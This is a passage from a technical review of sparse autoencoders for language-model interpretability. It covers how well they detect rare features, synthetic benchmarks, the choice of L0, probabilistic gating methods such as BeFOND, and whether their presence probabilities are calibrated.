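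The team also listed the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most. Many more of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list when the SAE was trained on retrieved text. This suggests that training on retrieved text gave some rare concepts a latent, but the lists do not measure how often those latents fire when the concept is present.

Retrieving passages by meaning worked better than retrieving them by shared keywords, especially on physics questions in a different format from the papers. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the SAE fitted the style of the examples. The same could easily happen with a few hundred examples of deception all from one kind of scenario.

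In another test, a classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using examples of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied partly on gender. Removing gender-related latents reduced this reliance, and using specialized SAEs raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12.5 percent. Gender is a common feature of biographies, so this result is better evidence that specialized SAEs learn cleaner latents within a subject than that they find rare ones.

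The second method, tilted empirical risk minimization, changes how training averages the losses L₁, …, L_N of the N tokens in a batch. It minimizes

(1/t) ln[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N))/N]

As t approaches zero, this objective becomes the ordinary average loss, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Each token influences the update in proportion to e^(tLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 0.2 and one token, whose feature has no latent, has a loss of 1. That token has 0.1 percent of the influence under ordinary averaging, 5 percent at t = 5, and 75 percent at t = 10.

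Muhamed and colleagues report that tilted training made latents more interpretable and better at detecting concepts, while the language model predicted text about equally well. They also report that tilting favors recall of rare concepts, while ordinary training gives more precise latents. Because the tilt depends on the size of the loss and not on rarity, it gives the same emphasis to tokens that are hard to reconstruct for other reasons.

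### Detection when the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* provides artificial data that are closer to language than independent random features. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions and generates each activation vector in stages:

- Correlated random numbers determine which features are present. Base rates follow a power law, from 40 percent for the most common feature to one in 2,000 for the rarest.
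- A hierarchy removes some of them. It has 128 trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if its parent, "dog", is too, and no two children of the same parent occur together.
- Each remaining feature gets a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with negative values set to zero.

On average, 34 features are present. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, as is presumably true for language models too. The benchmark matches each latent to the feature closest to it in direction, then measures precision (P) and recall (R) for that feature and combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

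In every SAE design, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. No setting achieved both high precision and high recall, and the best F1 was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974, with 98 percent precision and 97 percent recall. The activation vectors therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, since each probe had a threshold chosen to maximize its F1, while an SAE latent counted as firing at any value above zero.

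| Design | Detection (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, peaking at about 0.88 | Poor |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | In between, and nearly identical at L0 of 20 and 25 | In between |
| Matching pursuit | Poor | Best |

The matching pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the input that is still unexplained. When the benchmark packed the same features into fewer dimensions, this SAE explained more of the variance but detected features less well. It was therefore using overlaps between directions to reduce error without finding the features themselves.

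A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation vector several times, using only its first 128 latents, then its first 512, and so on. This should discourage absorption. If the first 128 latents include the dog latent but not the retriever latent, the dog latent needs to fire for that group to rebuild activations from retriever passages. The benchmark may also favor this design, because the group sizes of 128, 512 and 2,048 match the numbers of features at the top three levels of its trees. But Matryoshka SAEs also had the best F1 with a deeper hierarchy in which each feature had two children instead of four.

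These F1 scores are averages over latents, not features, so they don't fall when a feature has no latent of its own, as is the case for at least 12,288 of the 16,384 features. They do reflect closed gates, absorption and false alarms. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and scored how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. TopK did best (0.64 at an L0 of 20) and Matryoshka worst (0.31 at the same L0).

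One variation of the benchmark separates cases where a latent's gate stays closed from cases where the SAE has no latent for the feature. When feature strengths varied more, every SAE learned directions that matched the true features better, but F1 fell. Occasional strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak activations are hard to distinguish from interference.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, separated the two causes more directly. They also generated their data by multiplying a presence variable by a random strength, with about 60 features present at a time in 768 dimensions. They varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288, and the frequencies from equal to fully Zipfian. SAEs recovered features well when there were few of them and they were about equally common, and much less well as the number grew and the frequencies became more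 unequal.

The team then took SAEs trained on equally common features, kept the learned directions fixed, and replaced the encoder by solving directly for the few strengths that best rebuilt each input. The table gives the average similarity between learned and true directions, and the correlation between estimated and true strengths.

| SAE | True features | Directions | Strengths from the encoder | Strengths solved for each input |
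|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 3,072 features, the latents existed but the encoder used them poorly. The ReLU SAE's L0 hardly changed, from 67 to 64, so the improvement did not come from activating more latents, and lowering the thresholds would not have achieved it. With 12,288 features, most latents did not match any feature, so better strength estimates could not help.

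The team's own method, ConSDL, uses two stages throughout training. A penalized fit selects which latents are active, and a second fit estimates their strengths without the penalty. ConSDL recovered nearly all features in all 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, removing both the second stage and a component that keeps latents from duplicating one another left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead. Restoring only the second stage revived all of them. Shrinkage can therefore affect which latents exist as well as how strongly they fire.

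### What happens when L0 is wrong?

Researchers choose L0, directly or through λ, without knowing how many features are present. *Sparse but Wrong* finds that an incorrect L0 produces incorrect features.

In a simple example, features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. A occurs alone on 40 percent of inputs, B alone on another 40 percent, and both together on the remaining 20 percent. An SAE has two latents but can fire only one per input. If the latents point along A and B, the SAE drops one feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.20. Tilting A's latent 22.5 degrees toward B lowers the error to 0.12, so training favors the wrong direction. The tilted latent then fires on every input with both features, and B's latent misses a third of B's occurrences. If L0 is high enough for both latents to fire, the true directions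 give zero error, so tilting no longer helps.

When a latent is trained at too low an L0, its direction tilts toward another feature, so it responds partly to that feature. Changing the threshold after training does not correct the direction, and lowering the threshold makes the latent respond to the other feature more often.

An L0 that is too high causes different problems. Extra latents fire on interference, which lowers precision, and according to Song and colleagues, several combinations of latents can then explain the same input equally well. In their synthetic tests, fewer true features were recovered when k was too high or too low. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that for most designs, F1 peaked at a particular L0 and then fell, while the match between learned and true directions stayed high. So an L0 that is good for learning directions may be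 too high for detecting features.

Reconstruction error cannot identify the right L0 because it keeps falling as more latents fire. Song and colleagues suggest training several SAEs at each L0 and choosing the L0 at which their results agree most. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true directions in their synthetic data. But different runs can share the same mistake. Absorption lowers the training loss in every run, so it could appear consistently. Agreement averaged over all latents would also barely depend on the few that represent rare features.

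### Do the usual tests notice missing features?

Korznikov and colleagues checked whether standard tests can tell a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, another open Google model, and froze different parts at random values:

- a frozen decoder, in which the latents' directions are random and only the encoder learns;
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value;
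- a frozen encoder, in which each latent's response to the input is a random weighted sum, and only its threshold and direction in the decoder can change.

The baselines came close to the trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, according to the abstract. Probing here means identifying a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the single most informative latent. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

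The baselines are less random than they sound. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that value, whereas unrelated directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. The first two baselines also let the encoder learn when each latent should fire. The frozen encoder is the fairest comparison for a detector. Its best latent identified concepts with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 50 percent for guessing. In 30 comparisons across three sites in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

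Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Training improves detection, but random weights give more than half of the improvement over guessing. A latent's correlation with a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned that concept.

Chanin examined how well tests of SAEs work, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. For single features common enough for the SAEs to represent, probing accuracy correlated with how well the SAEs had learned the true directions (rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76). For rarer features, the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.23, as expected if the SAEs had no latents for them.

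Two other tests did badly. One measures how well removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier, and a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on it. The other measures whether removing latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as SAE training progressed on Gemma-2-2B.

Even the better test does not distinguish good SAEs well. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the match between learned and true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps explain why partly random SAEs can score almost as well as trained ones.

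The synthetic probing tasks also use equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A latent with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent would score 95 percent on such a task. If the feature occurred in one of every 10,000 cases, only about one in 500 of the cases the latent flagged would contain it.

### From synthetic data to a real model

SynthSAEBench presents its data as a minimum test because a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real data in other respects, and the studies differ widely in how densely they pack features into the space. The last column of the table estimates the interference for random directions, as a share of a typical feature's strength.

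| Synthetic data | Dimensions | Features present at once | Rarest base rate | Standard deviation of an absent feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 1 in 316,000 | 0.46 |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 60 | Roughly 1 in 2,000 | 0.28 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 34 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.21 |

Only the data of Korznikov and colleagues include features rarer than one in 2,000, and those data also have by far the most interference. Their results show that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while missing almost every rare feature, but not how rare a feature must be before an SAE for a language model misses it.

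Rankings of methods are even less certain to carry over. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained SAEs on two versions of the same synthetic data, one of them rescaled before training. When they changed how the underlying features were generated, average recovery fell from 0.84 to 0.48 for one version and rose from 0.50 to 0.84 for the other. TopK's large lead in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues also disappeared on Gemma-2-2B, where partly random TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one.

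ConSDL's results on real models are mixed too. On two small language models and two vision models, its latents agreed more across training runs than those of ordinary SAEs. But when Choi and colleagues used the single most informative latent to detect each of 113 properties of text, ConSDL did no better than the best SAEs. It ranked a positive case above a negative one 73 percent of the time on Pythia-160M and 74 percent on GPT-2 Small, while the best SAEs scored 73 and 75 percent.

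## Does a gate that outputs a probability do better than a hard threshold?

A hard gate gives the same answer for a score just above its threshold as for one far above it. A gate could instead output a presence probability. In the earlier example with μ = 4 and a base rate π of 0.01 percent, Bayes' rule gives the presence probability p for a score s:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + μ(s − μ/2)

The left side is the log-odds of presence. A score of 3.6 means a 5.7 percent chance that the feature is present, 4.3 means 50 percent and 5 means 94 percent. If the base rate were 1 percent, a score of 3.6 would mean 86 percent.

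The probability always rises with the score here, so flagging every case above 50 percent gives the same misses and false alarms as flagging every score above 4.30. The probability is still useful, because users can choose a cut-off based on how much each kind of error matters to them, and the second stage can account for uncertainty about whether the feature is present. But it can improve detection only by using information that the score leaves out, such as which other features are present.

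### Why exact probabilities are out of reach

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses a wet lawn to illustrate the role of other features. Rain adds 2 to a reading of the lawn's wetness and 3 to a reading of the roof's. A sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn reading only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10 percent, and each reading has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.05. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each of the four possible on-off patterns.

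| Pattern | Before any reading | Lawn 2, roof 1.5 | Lawn 2, roof 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 42.1% | 2.3% |
| Rain only | 9% | 28.7% | 94.4% |
| Sprinkler only | 9% | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| Both | 1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Adding the last two rows gives the sprinkler's probability, which is 29 percent when the roof reading is ambiguous and 3 percent when the roof is clearly wet. The lawn reading is the same in both cases, but rain accounts for it in the second. Statisticians call this effect explaining away.

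M latents can be on or off in 2^M different patterns, which is about 10^4,932 for an SAE with 16,384 latents. Even if exactly 34 latents were active, there would be about 10^105 patterns to add up.

An ordinary encoder can't avoid this sum. For two overlapping features and noise with variance 1, the log-odds of feature 1 are

a₁ + ln[(1 + e^(a₂ − w))/(1 + e^(a₂))]

where a₁ and a₂ are the log-odds each feature would have if the other were known to be absent, and w is the dot product of their directions. When feature 2 is clearly absent, the second term is close to zero. When feature 2 is clearly present, the term is close to −w, which removes the overlap from feature 1's evidence. A JumpReLU latent computes one fixed weighted sum of the activation vector, so it cannot make this correction only when feature 2 is present.

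The paper proves that if the feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability for every input. This result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and tied-weight Gated SAEs, and to BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. It does not apply to TopK SAEs, where whether each latent fires depends on the scores of all the others. The proof does not establish how large the error is. In the lawn example, the best single-sum encoder the team could fit gave the sprinkler a probability of 14 percent when the true value was 29 percent, and 6 percent when it was 3 percent.

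### Early networks with a spike and a slab

Neural networks with separate variables for presence and strength predate SAEs for language models. *A Spike and Slab Restricted Boltzmann Machine* (Courville, Bergstra and Bengio, 2011) gave each hidden unit a binary spike for presence and a real-valued slab for strength. This design allows block Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws groups of variables at random, given the current values of the rest, instead of listing every pattern of spikes.

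*Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) uses the same pair of variables in a model closer to an SAE. Each unit adds its direction to the reconstruction, multiplied by the spike and the slab, so the spike acts as the gate and the slab as the magnitude. Exact inference was intractable, so Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio used variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the exact answer. Designing the procedure for graphics processors let them use far more latents and training data.

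Both papers tested their models on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues' method outperformed both ordinary sparse coding and the earlier spike-and-slab network, and it won a 2011 transfer-learning contest. These tests measure how useful the features are for classifying images, but not whether a feature given a 70 percent probability of being present is present 70 percent of the time.

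### How can training adjust a random gate?

A random gate that is either 0 or 1 has the same problem as the step function in a Gated SAE. Raising its probability slightly almost never changes the outcome of a particular draw, so the loss has no slope for training to follow. The Binary Concrete distribution solves this by replacing the on-off draw with a smooth one:

g = sigmoid((a + ln u − ln(1 − u))/τ)

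Here a is the gate's log-odds, u is a random number between 0 and 1, τ is a setting called the temperature, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All the randomness is in u, so for a given u the output g changes smoothly with a. If a = 0 and τ = 1, draws of u = 0.4 and u = 0.7 give gates of 0.4 and 0.7. With τ = 0.1, the same draws give 0.017 and 0.9998. A low temperature therefore brings the gate closer to a real on-off choice, but it also means that g barely changes with a for most draws.

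These gates never reach exactly zero. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, fixed this with the hard concrete distribution. It stretches g to an interval that runs from γ, just below 0, to ζ, just above 1, and then clips it back to between 0 and 1. The probability that the gate is not zero is

sigmoid(a − τ ln(−γ/ζ))

Summing each gate's probability of being open gives the expected number of open gates, so training can penalize L0 directly. JumpReLU training instead has to estimate the effect on L0 from the few scores near each threshold.

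However, the probability that the gate is open depends partly on the designer's settings. With a = 0, τ = 2/3 and an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, the gate is exactly zero in 17 percent of draws, exactly one in another 17 percent, and between the two in the rest. It is therefore open, meaning above zero, in 83 percent of draws, even though a log-odds of a = 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 percent.

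Louizos and colleagues used their gates to remove weights from a network, so each gate applied to a weight, not to a feature of one input. *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) added Binary Concrete gates to the latents of TopK SAEs. In an ordinary TopK SAE, a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and stays dead. Random gates sometimes let such latents through. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, the gated SAEs reconstructed activation vectors better when few latents were active, and more of their latents stayed in use.

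The paper's abstract calls the outputs of existing SAEs uncalibrated and describes the new ones as "more correlated with the confidence of feature presence". Correlation is much weaker than calibration. For example, if a feature is present in 1, 2 and 3 percent of the cases where its gate outputs 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, the outputs correlate perfectly with how often the feature is present, but every output is at least 30 times too high.

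A sigmoid used in training does not have to appear in the finished gate. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a step gate that outputs 0 or 1, with no strength, and uses the slope of a sigmoid only to train it. The loss also discourages latents from firing often, using each latent's average firing rate over a batch, which is not the probability that the feature is present on a given token.

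### What happens when the noise comes before the gate?

Another approach adds noise to the scores and then applies an ordinary gate. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on GELU-1L with SAEs of 2,048 latents. The encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each latent, draws a score from the normal distribution they define, and keeps the 256 largest scores. The loss includes a penalty that pulls each distribution toward a standard normal.

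The noise made the choice of latents almost random. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the median gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped was 0.0001, while the smallest noise the design allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. In one noisy model, 71 percent of the latents chosen for a token were outside the top 256 by mean score. Only 11 percent of the latents chosen in either of two passes over the same token were chosen in both, compared with 7 percent for random choices.

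The noisy SAE also reconstructed its input less accurately, explaining 33 percent of the variance compared with 90 percent for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing the penalty raised the noisy SAE's figure only to 35 percent, so nearly all of the gap came from the noise.

JumpReLU SAEs activated latents more consistently but did not stay at their target of 256 active latents. They fell short of it at the two highest noise levels and overshot it at the third-highest, with 331. At lower noise levels, they had between about 268 and 320 active latents, and two passes shared 71 to 72 percent of them.

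If the encoder is run many times, the share of passes in which a latent fires depends on the noise as well as the latent's score. With a threshold θ, a mean score m and noise with standard deviation σ, that share is Φ((m − θ)/σ). If m is 0.1 above the threshold, the share is 98 percent for σ = 0.05 and 69 percent for σ = 0.2. Training sets σ to balance reconstruction against the penalty, not to match how often the latent is wrong, so the share can't be taken as the probability that the latent is present. The paper suggests putting the noise in the selection decision instead, as concrete gates do, or using a spike-and-slab prior.

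### A gate made from the encoder's own uncertainty

In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also draw random scores but use each score's standard deviation σ as a gate. Their method, VAEase, multiplies each random score by 1 − σ before decoding. The penalty pushes an unused latent toward σ = 1, so its noise is multiplied by zero. A latent that helps reconstruction gets a σ close to zero, so its score passes through almost unchanged.

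The quantity 1 − σ lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a presence probability. Lu and colleagues analyze data that lie exactly on a few low-dimensional surfaces and show that in the best solution every σ approaches either 0 or 1, so VAEase's gate is hard in the limit. A well-calibrated gate would give intermediate values whenever the evidence was ambiguous.

Synthetic tests of VAEase compare the number of active latents with the true dimension of each surface. For three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, and a TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7. The count of active latents comes from averaging σ over each subspace and then applying a cut-off, so the test does not check the gate on individual inputs.

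VAEase reconstructed activation vectors from a Pythia model more accurately than TopK did, and with fewer active latents. Its reconstruction error was 39.5 with 22.5 active latents on average, while TopK's was 45.1 with 30. The result does not show whether VAEase's latents fired when the right features were present, because these data have no explicit ground truth, as Lu and colleagues note.

### BeFOND: updating each latent in light of the others

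*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proposed BeFOND, a method with no encoder, in October 2026. Each latent is either on or off and has its own prior probability of being on. BeFOND starts from these priors and updates every latent's probability r several times. At each step, it adds the evidence from the activation vector and subtracts the part that overlapping latents already explain, in proportion to their current probabilities.

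In the lawn example, with the priors held fixed, this process gives the sprinkler and rain a probability of 23 percent each when the roof reading is ambiguous, while the exact answer is 29 percent. When the roof is wet, it gives the sprinkler 2.0 percent instead of 3.3, and rain 97.4 percent instead of 96.1. On average it comes closer to the exact answer than the best single-sum encoder does. But all four values are too far from 50 percent, even though BeFOND has the true priors and directions, because it treats the latents as independent given the reading.

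BeFOND does not estimate magnitude separately, so a feature's strength affects the estimated probability that it is present. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and a latent has a direction of squared length W that does not overlap any other. If the feature is present at a fraction q of full strength, the evidence adds W(q − 1/2) to the log-odds. This term is zero at half strength and negative below it, so a feature present at less than half strength lowers its own estimated probability.

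The training rule is meant to address the slow learning of rare features. Ordinary gradient descent corrects their directions more slowly, so a feature present on 0.05 percent of inputs takes about 800 times as long to learn as one present on 40 percent. Adam, the optimizer used to train most SAEs, partly compensates, but a simplified analysis in the paper still gives a ratio of at least √800, or about 28.

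BeFOND uses a natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predicted distribution. This divides out the base rate, so in theory the model learns rare and common features at the same speed. This is exact only while the inferred probabilities stay fixed and the prior and inferred activation statistics match. The natural gradient also speeds up learning from the available examples without adding more, so a feature with a base rate of one in 2,000 still appears only about once in each training batch of 2,048.

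### Does BeFOND find more rare features?

The team tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. They matched latents to features one to one by direction and calculated an F1 score for each feature. "Rare F1" is the average score over the rarest quarter of features. The table gives the mean of three training runs, except in the third column, which shows one run of each baseline, modified to prevent dead latents.

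| Method | Rare F1 | Rare F1 with fewer dead latents | Dead latents, original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.952 | – | 0.3 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.824 | – | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.726 | – | 570 |
| ReLU | 0.524 | – | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 | 8,092 |

BeFOND has the highest score by a clear margin, but the table does not show that probabilities are the reason. The mean-field baseline also infers a probability for each latent over several steps, and it scores lower than matching pursuit, which uses hard selection. Half of the original JumpReLU latents were dead, and reviving most of them raised rare F1 from 0.187 to 0.729 without making the gate probabilistic.

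Other comparisons suggest that the training rule and explaining away matter. Rare F1 reached 0.28 after 1,000 updates when the model used the natural gradient for both inference and learning. Versions that learned directions by ordinary gradient descent still scored lower after 100,000 updates, including one that kept natural-gradient inference. The team tuned each version separately, so other settings differed too.

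In another test, the team compressed the same features into 256 dimensions and turned off the interactions between latents. The average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.28 without interactions and 0.69 with interactions that let latents suppress one another. At this level of overlap, accounting for other latents affects both which directions the model learns and how it reads them.

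Better inference may not be enough when an SAE's learned directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, kept those directions and replaced the encoder with a method that solves for the best strengths on each input. This did not close the performance gap, although the same kind of problem was solvable with good directions. If a latent points the wrong way, a gate's probability refers to the presence of something other than the intended feature.

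SynthSAEBench has no features rarer than one in 2,000, so BeFOND's high F1 on rare features is no evidence of how well it detects features that occur once in 10,000 or a million tokens. BeFOND also took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

### Are any of these probabilities calibrated?

Testing calibration requires comparing each predicted probability with how often the feature is present, using cases where its presence or absence is known. The four recent designs were mostly evaluated on other criteria.

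| Design | First-stage output | Known truth in the tests | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic TopK | A random gate | None given in the abstract | Reconstruction, latents in use, correlation with confidence |
| Noise before TopK or JumpReLU | Yes or no | None | Variance explained, consistency of selection, L0 |
| VAEase | 1 − σ | Dimension of each synthetic surface | Number of active latents, reconstruction error |
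| BeFOND | A probability r | Which synthetic features are present | Directions, and yes-or-no decisions at r > 0.5 |

BeFOND comes closest to testing whether the gate's probability, r, is accurate, since SynthSAEBench records which features are present. But its F1 scores count a feature as present whether r is 51 or 99 percent. They show that r > 0.5 is a good rule for that benchmark, but they don't measure how accurate r is. The lawn example compares probabilities with exact values, but it has only two latents.

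The version of BeFOND used in the benchmark is also unlikely to be calibrated. After each step it replaces the prior with its latest estimate, then applies the same evidence again. The benchmark used 200 steps. For an isolated latent, the log-odds after T steps are

ln(π/(1 − π)) + (T/β) × evidence

where β, set to 1.6, controls how strongly the prior holds back each update. Take a direction of length 3.5, the target length in these runs, noise variance of 1, a base rate of one in 10,000, and a feature at 60 percent of full strength. The evidence is 1.225, so applying Bayes' rule once gives a probability of 0.03 percent. After 200 steps, BeFOND's update rule gives a probability of almost exactly 1. The base rate has almost no effect by then, and r > 0.5 mostly tests whether the evidence is positive. This calculation follows from the update rule and is not in the paper.

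Results on Gemma-2-2B suggest that repeated updates also hurt detection. Using one latent per concept, chosen from 524,288, BeFOND identified concepts with 78.9 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for the best SAE trained on the same data, but its accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND was slightly more accurate than BatchTopK but ranked a positive case above a negative one less often, 78.1 percent of the time compared with 79.8. Probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 could explain the worse ranking, because they no longer separate strong evidence from moderate evidence. Comparing r with each feature's true frequency on SynthSAEBench, after one step and after 200, could test that explanation directly.

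## What does the magnitude tell a detector once the gate is open?

In a hurdle model, any positive reading means the feature is present, and the size of the reading indicates only how strong the feature is. In a mixture model such as spike-and-slab, the size also affects the probability that the feature is present.

### Strength as evidence

One can test what a latent's strength indicates by sorting the tokens on which it fires into groups by strength and checking what share of each group has the feature. The share rises with strength if strength is evidence that the feature is present, and stays the same if strength measures only the feature's degree.

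In a 2023 study of a one-layer model, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers measured how often tokens were Arabic at different activation levels of a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script is a convenient test because a token either belongs to it or doesn't. It made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens. When the latent was barely active, 25 percent of the tokens were Arabic, and when its activation was above 5, 98 percent were.

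The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given strength is when the feature is present than when it is absent. Multiplying the odds of presence before the reading by this ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds before the reading are 0.0013. A share of 25 percent means odds of 1/3, so the ratio is 256, and a share of 98 percent means odds of 49, so the ratio is about 37,600. The last column applies the same ratios to a script ten times rarer.

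| Latent's activation | Tokens that are Arabic | Likelihood ratio | Tokens with the feature, if ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely above zero | 25% | 256 | 3% |
| Anything above zero | 81% | 3,300 | 30% |
| Above 5 | 98% | 37,600 | 83% |

A detector that uses only the gate treats every firing as if it were in the middle row, so for the rarer script it can't distinguish a 3 percent chance from an 83 percent chance.

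Weak activations are also harder to explain for latents in general. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to distinguish passages that activated the latent from passages that did not. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations. This was not because the explanations were based only on strong examples, since they drew equally on examples from ten levels of strength. Accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict a component's output from its input, so some of the unreliability depends on the type of network.

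Weak activations can still carry some meaning. Templeton and colleagues found that a latent for transit infrastructure, such as tunnels and bridges, fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. This is a false alarm for a detector of transit infrastructure, but it isn't random noise, because a through-hole, like a tunnel, is a passage through something solid.

A larger value can be weaker evidence that the feature is present. In the toy example used for the Gated SAE, the evidence for presence peaked at a score of 2.67 and weakened above it. A detector therefore needs the distribution of values both when the feature is present and when it is absent.

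### Signals concentrated in the upper tail

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured these two distributions for labeled concepts in images and text. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation vector with a concept's direction. Even at the best layer for one image dataset, only about 40 percent of tokens labeled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token that did.

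The team therefore classified a concept as present if any token exceeded a high threshold, which is the same as comparing the maximum across tokens with that threshold. With linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, this gave F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45 on three text datasets, compared with 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35 for the best alternative. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 percent of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold, because lower thresholds admitted too much noise.

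A detector can miss 90 percent of a concept's tokens and still find the concept in a passage that contains enough of them. If each token has an independent 10 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, a passage with 30 of them has a 96 percent chance of at least one detection. With five such tokens, the chance is only 41 percent, so this approach works better for features that last for many tokens than for brief ones.

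Goldberg and colleagues suggest that attention, which moves information between tokens in a language model, creates the upper tail. They prove that in a simplified model, an attention head aligned with a concept widens the gaps between tokens' scores, and that gaps among the highest scores can widen fastest.

The result was different for SAE latents. Detection was about equally good whether the threshold kept a small or large share of the concept's activations, and the maximum did about as well as the mean (0.43 against 0.42, 0.63 against 0.63 and 0.39 against 0.39 on the same text datasets). Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty had already removed weak responses and, through shrinkage, reduced the contrast between strong and moderate ones. The shrinkage explanation would not apply to a JumpReLU SAE, whose penalty does not depend on activation strength. The SAEs also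 came from different models, CLIP and Gemma, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the difference.

### From a strength to a probability

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, convert a latent's strength into a probability for each of several concepts. For news articles, the concepts are world, sports, business and science. The team estimates the density f of the latent's activations separately for each concept, then calculates the probability of concept c at activation x as

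P(c | x) = f_c(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_k(x))

They use this to suppress a concept by multiplying each activation by 1 − P(c | x). Activations typical of sports articles shrink almost to zero, while those equally common in all four categories lose only a quarter of their strength. The method removed concepts more selectively from SAE latents than from the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Setting the chosen units to zero regardless of their strength was more selective with SAE latents in only 19 of 40. This suggests that the strengths contain information about the concept that the gate alone discards, although the experiments tested suppression, not detection.

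The team also measured how well each unit's activations separated the concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On news articles, the model's own neurons averaged 0.37, and the latents of two SAEs averaged 0.65 and 0.71. But a unit that fires for only one concept scores 1 even if it fired just once, so rarely active latents can raise the average by chance.

The formula assumes that all concepts are equally common, which suits a balanced dataset but not a rare feature. With two concepts, if an activation is nine times as common for the first as for the second, the formula gives the first a probability of 90 percent. If the first concept has a base rate of one in 10,000, the correct probability is 0.09 percent.

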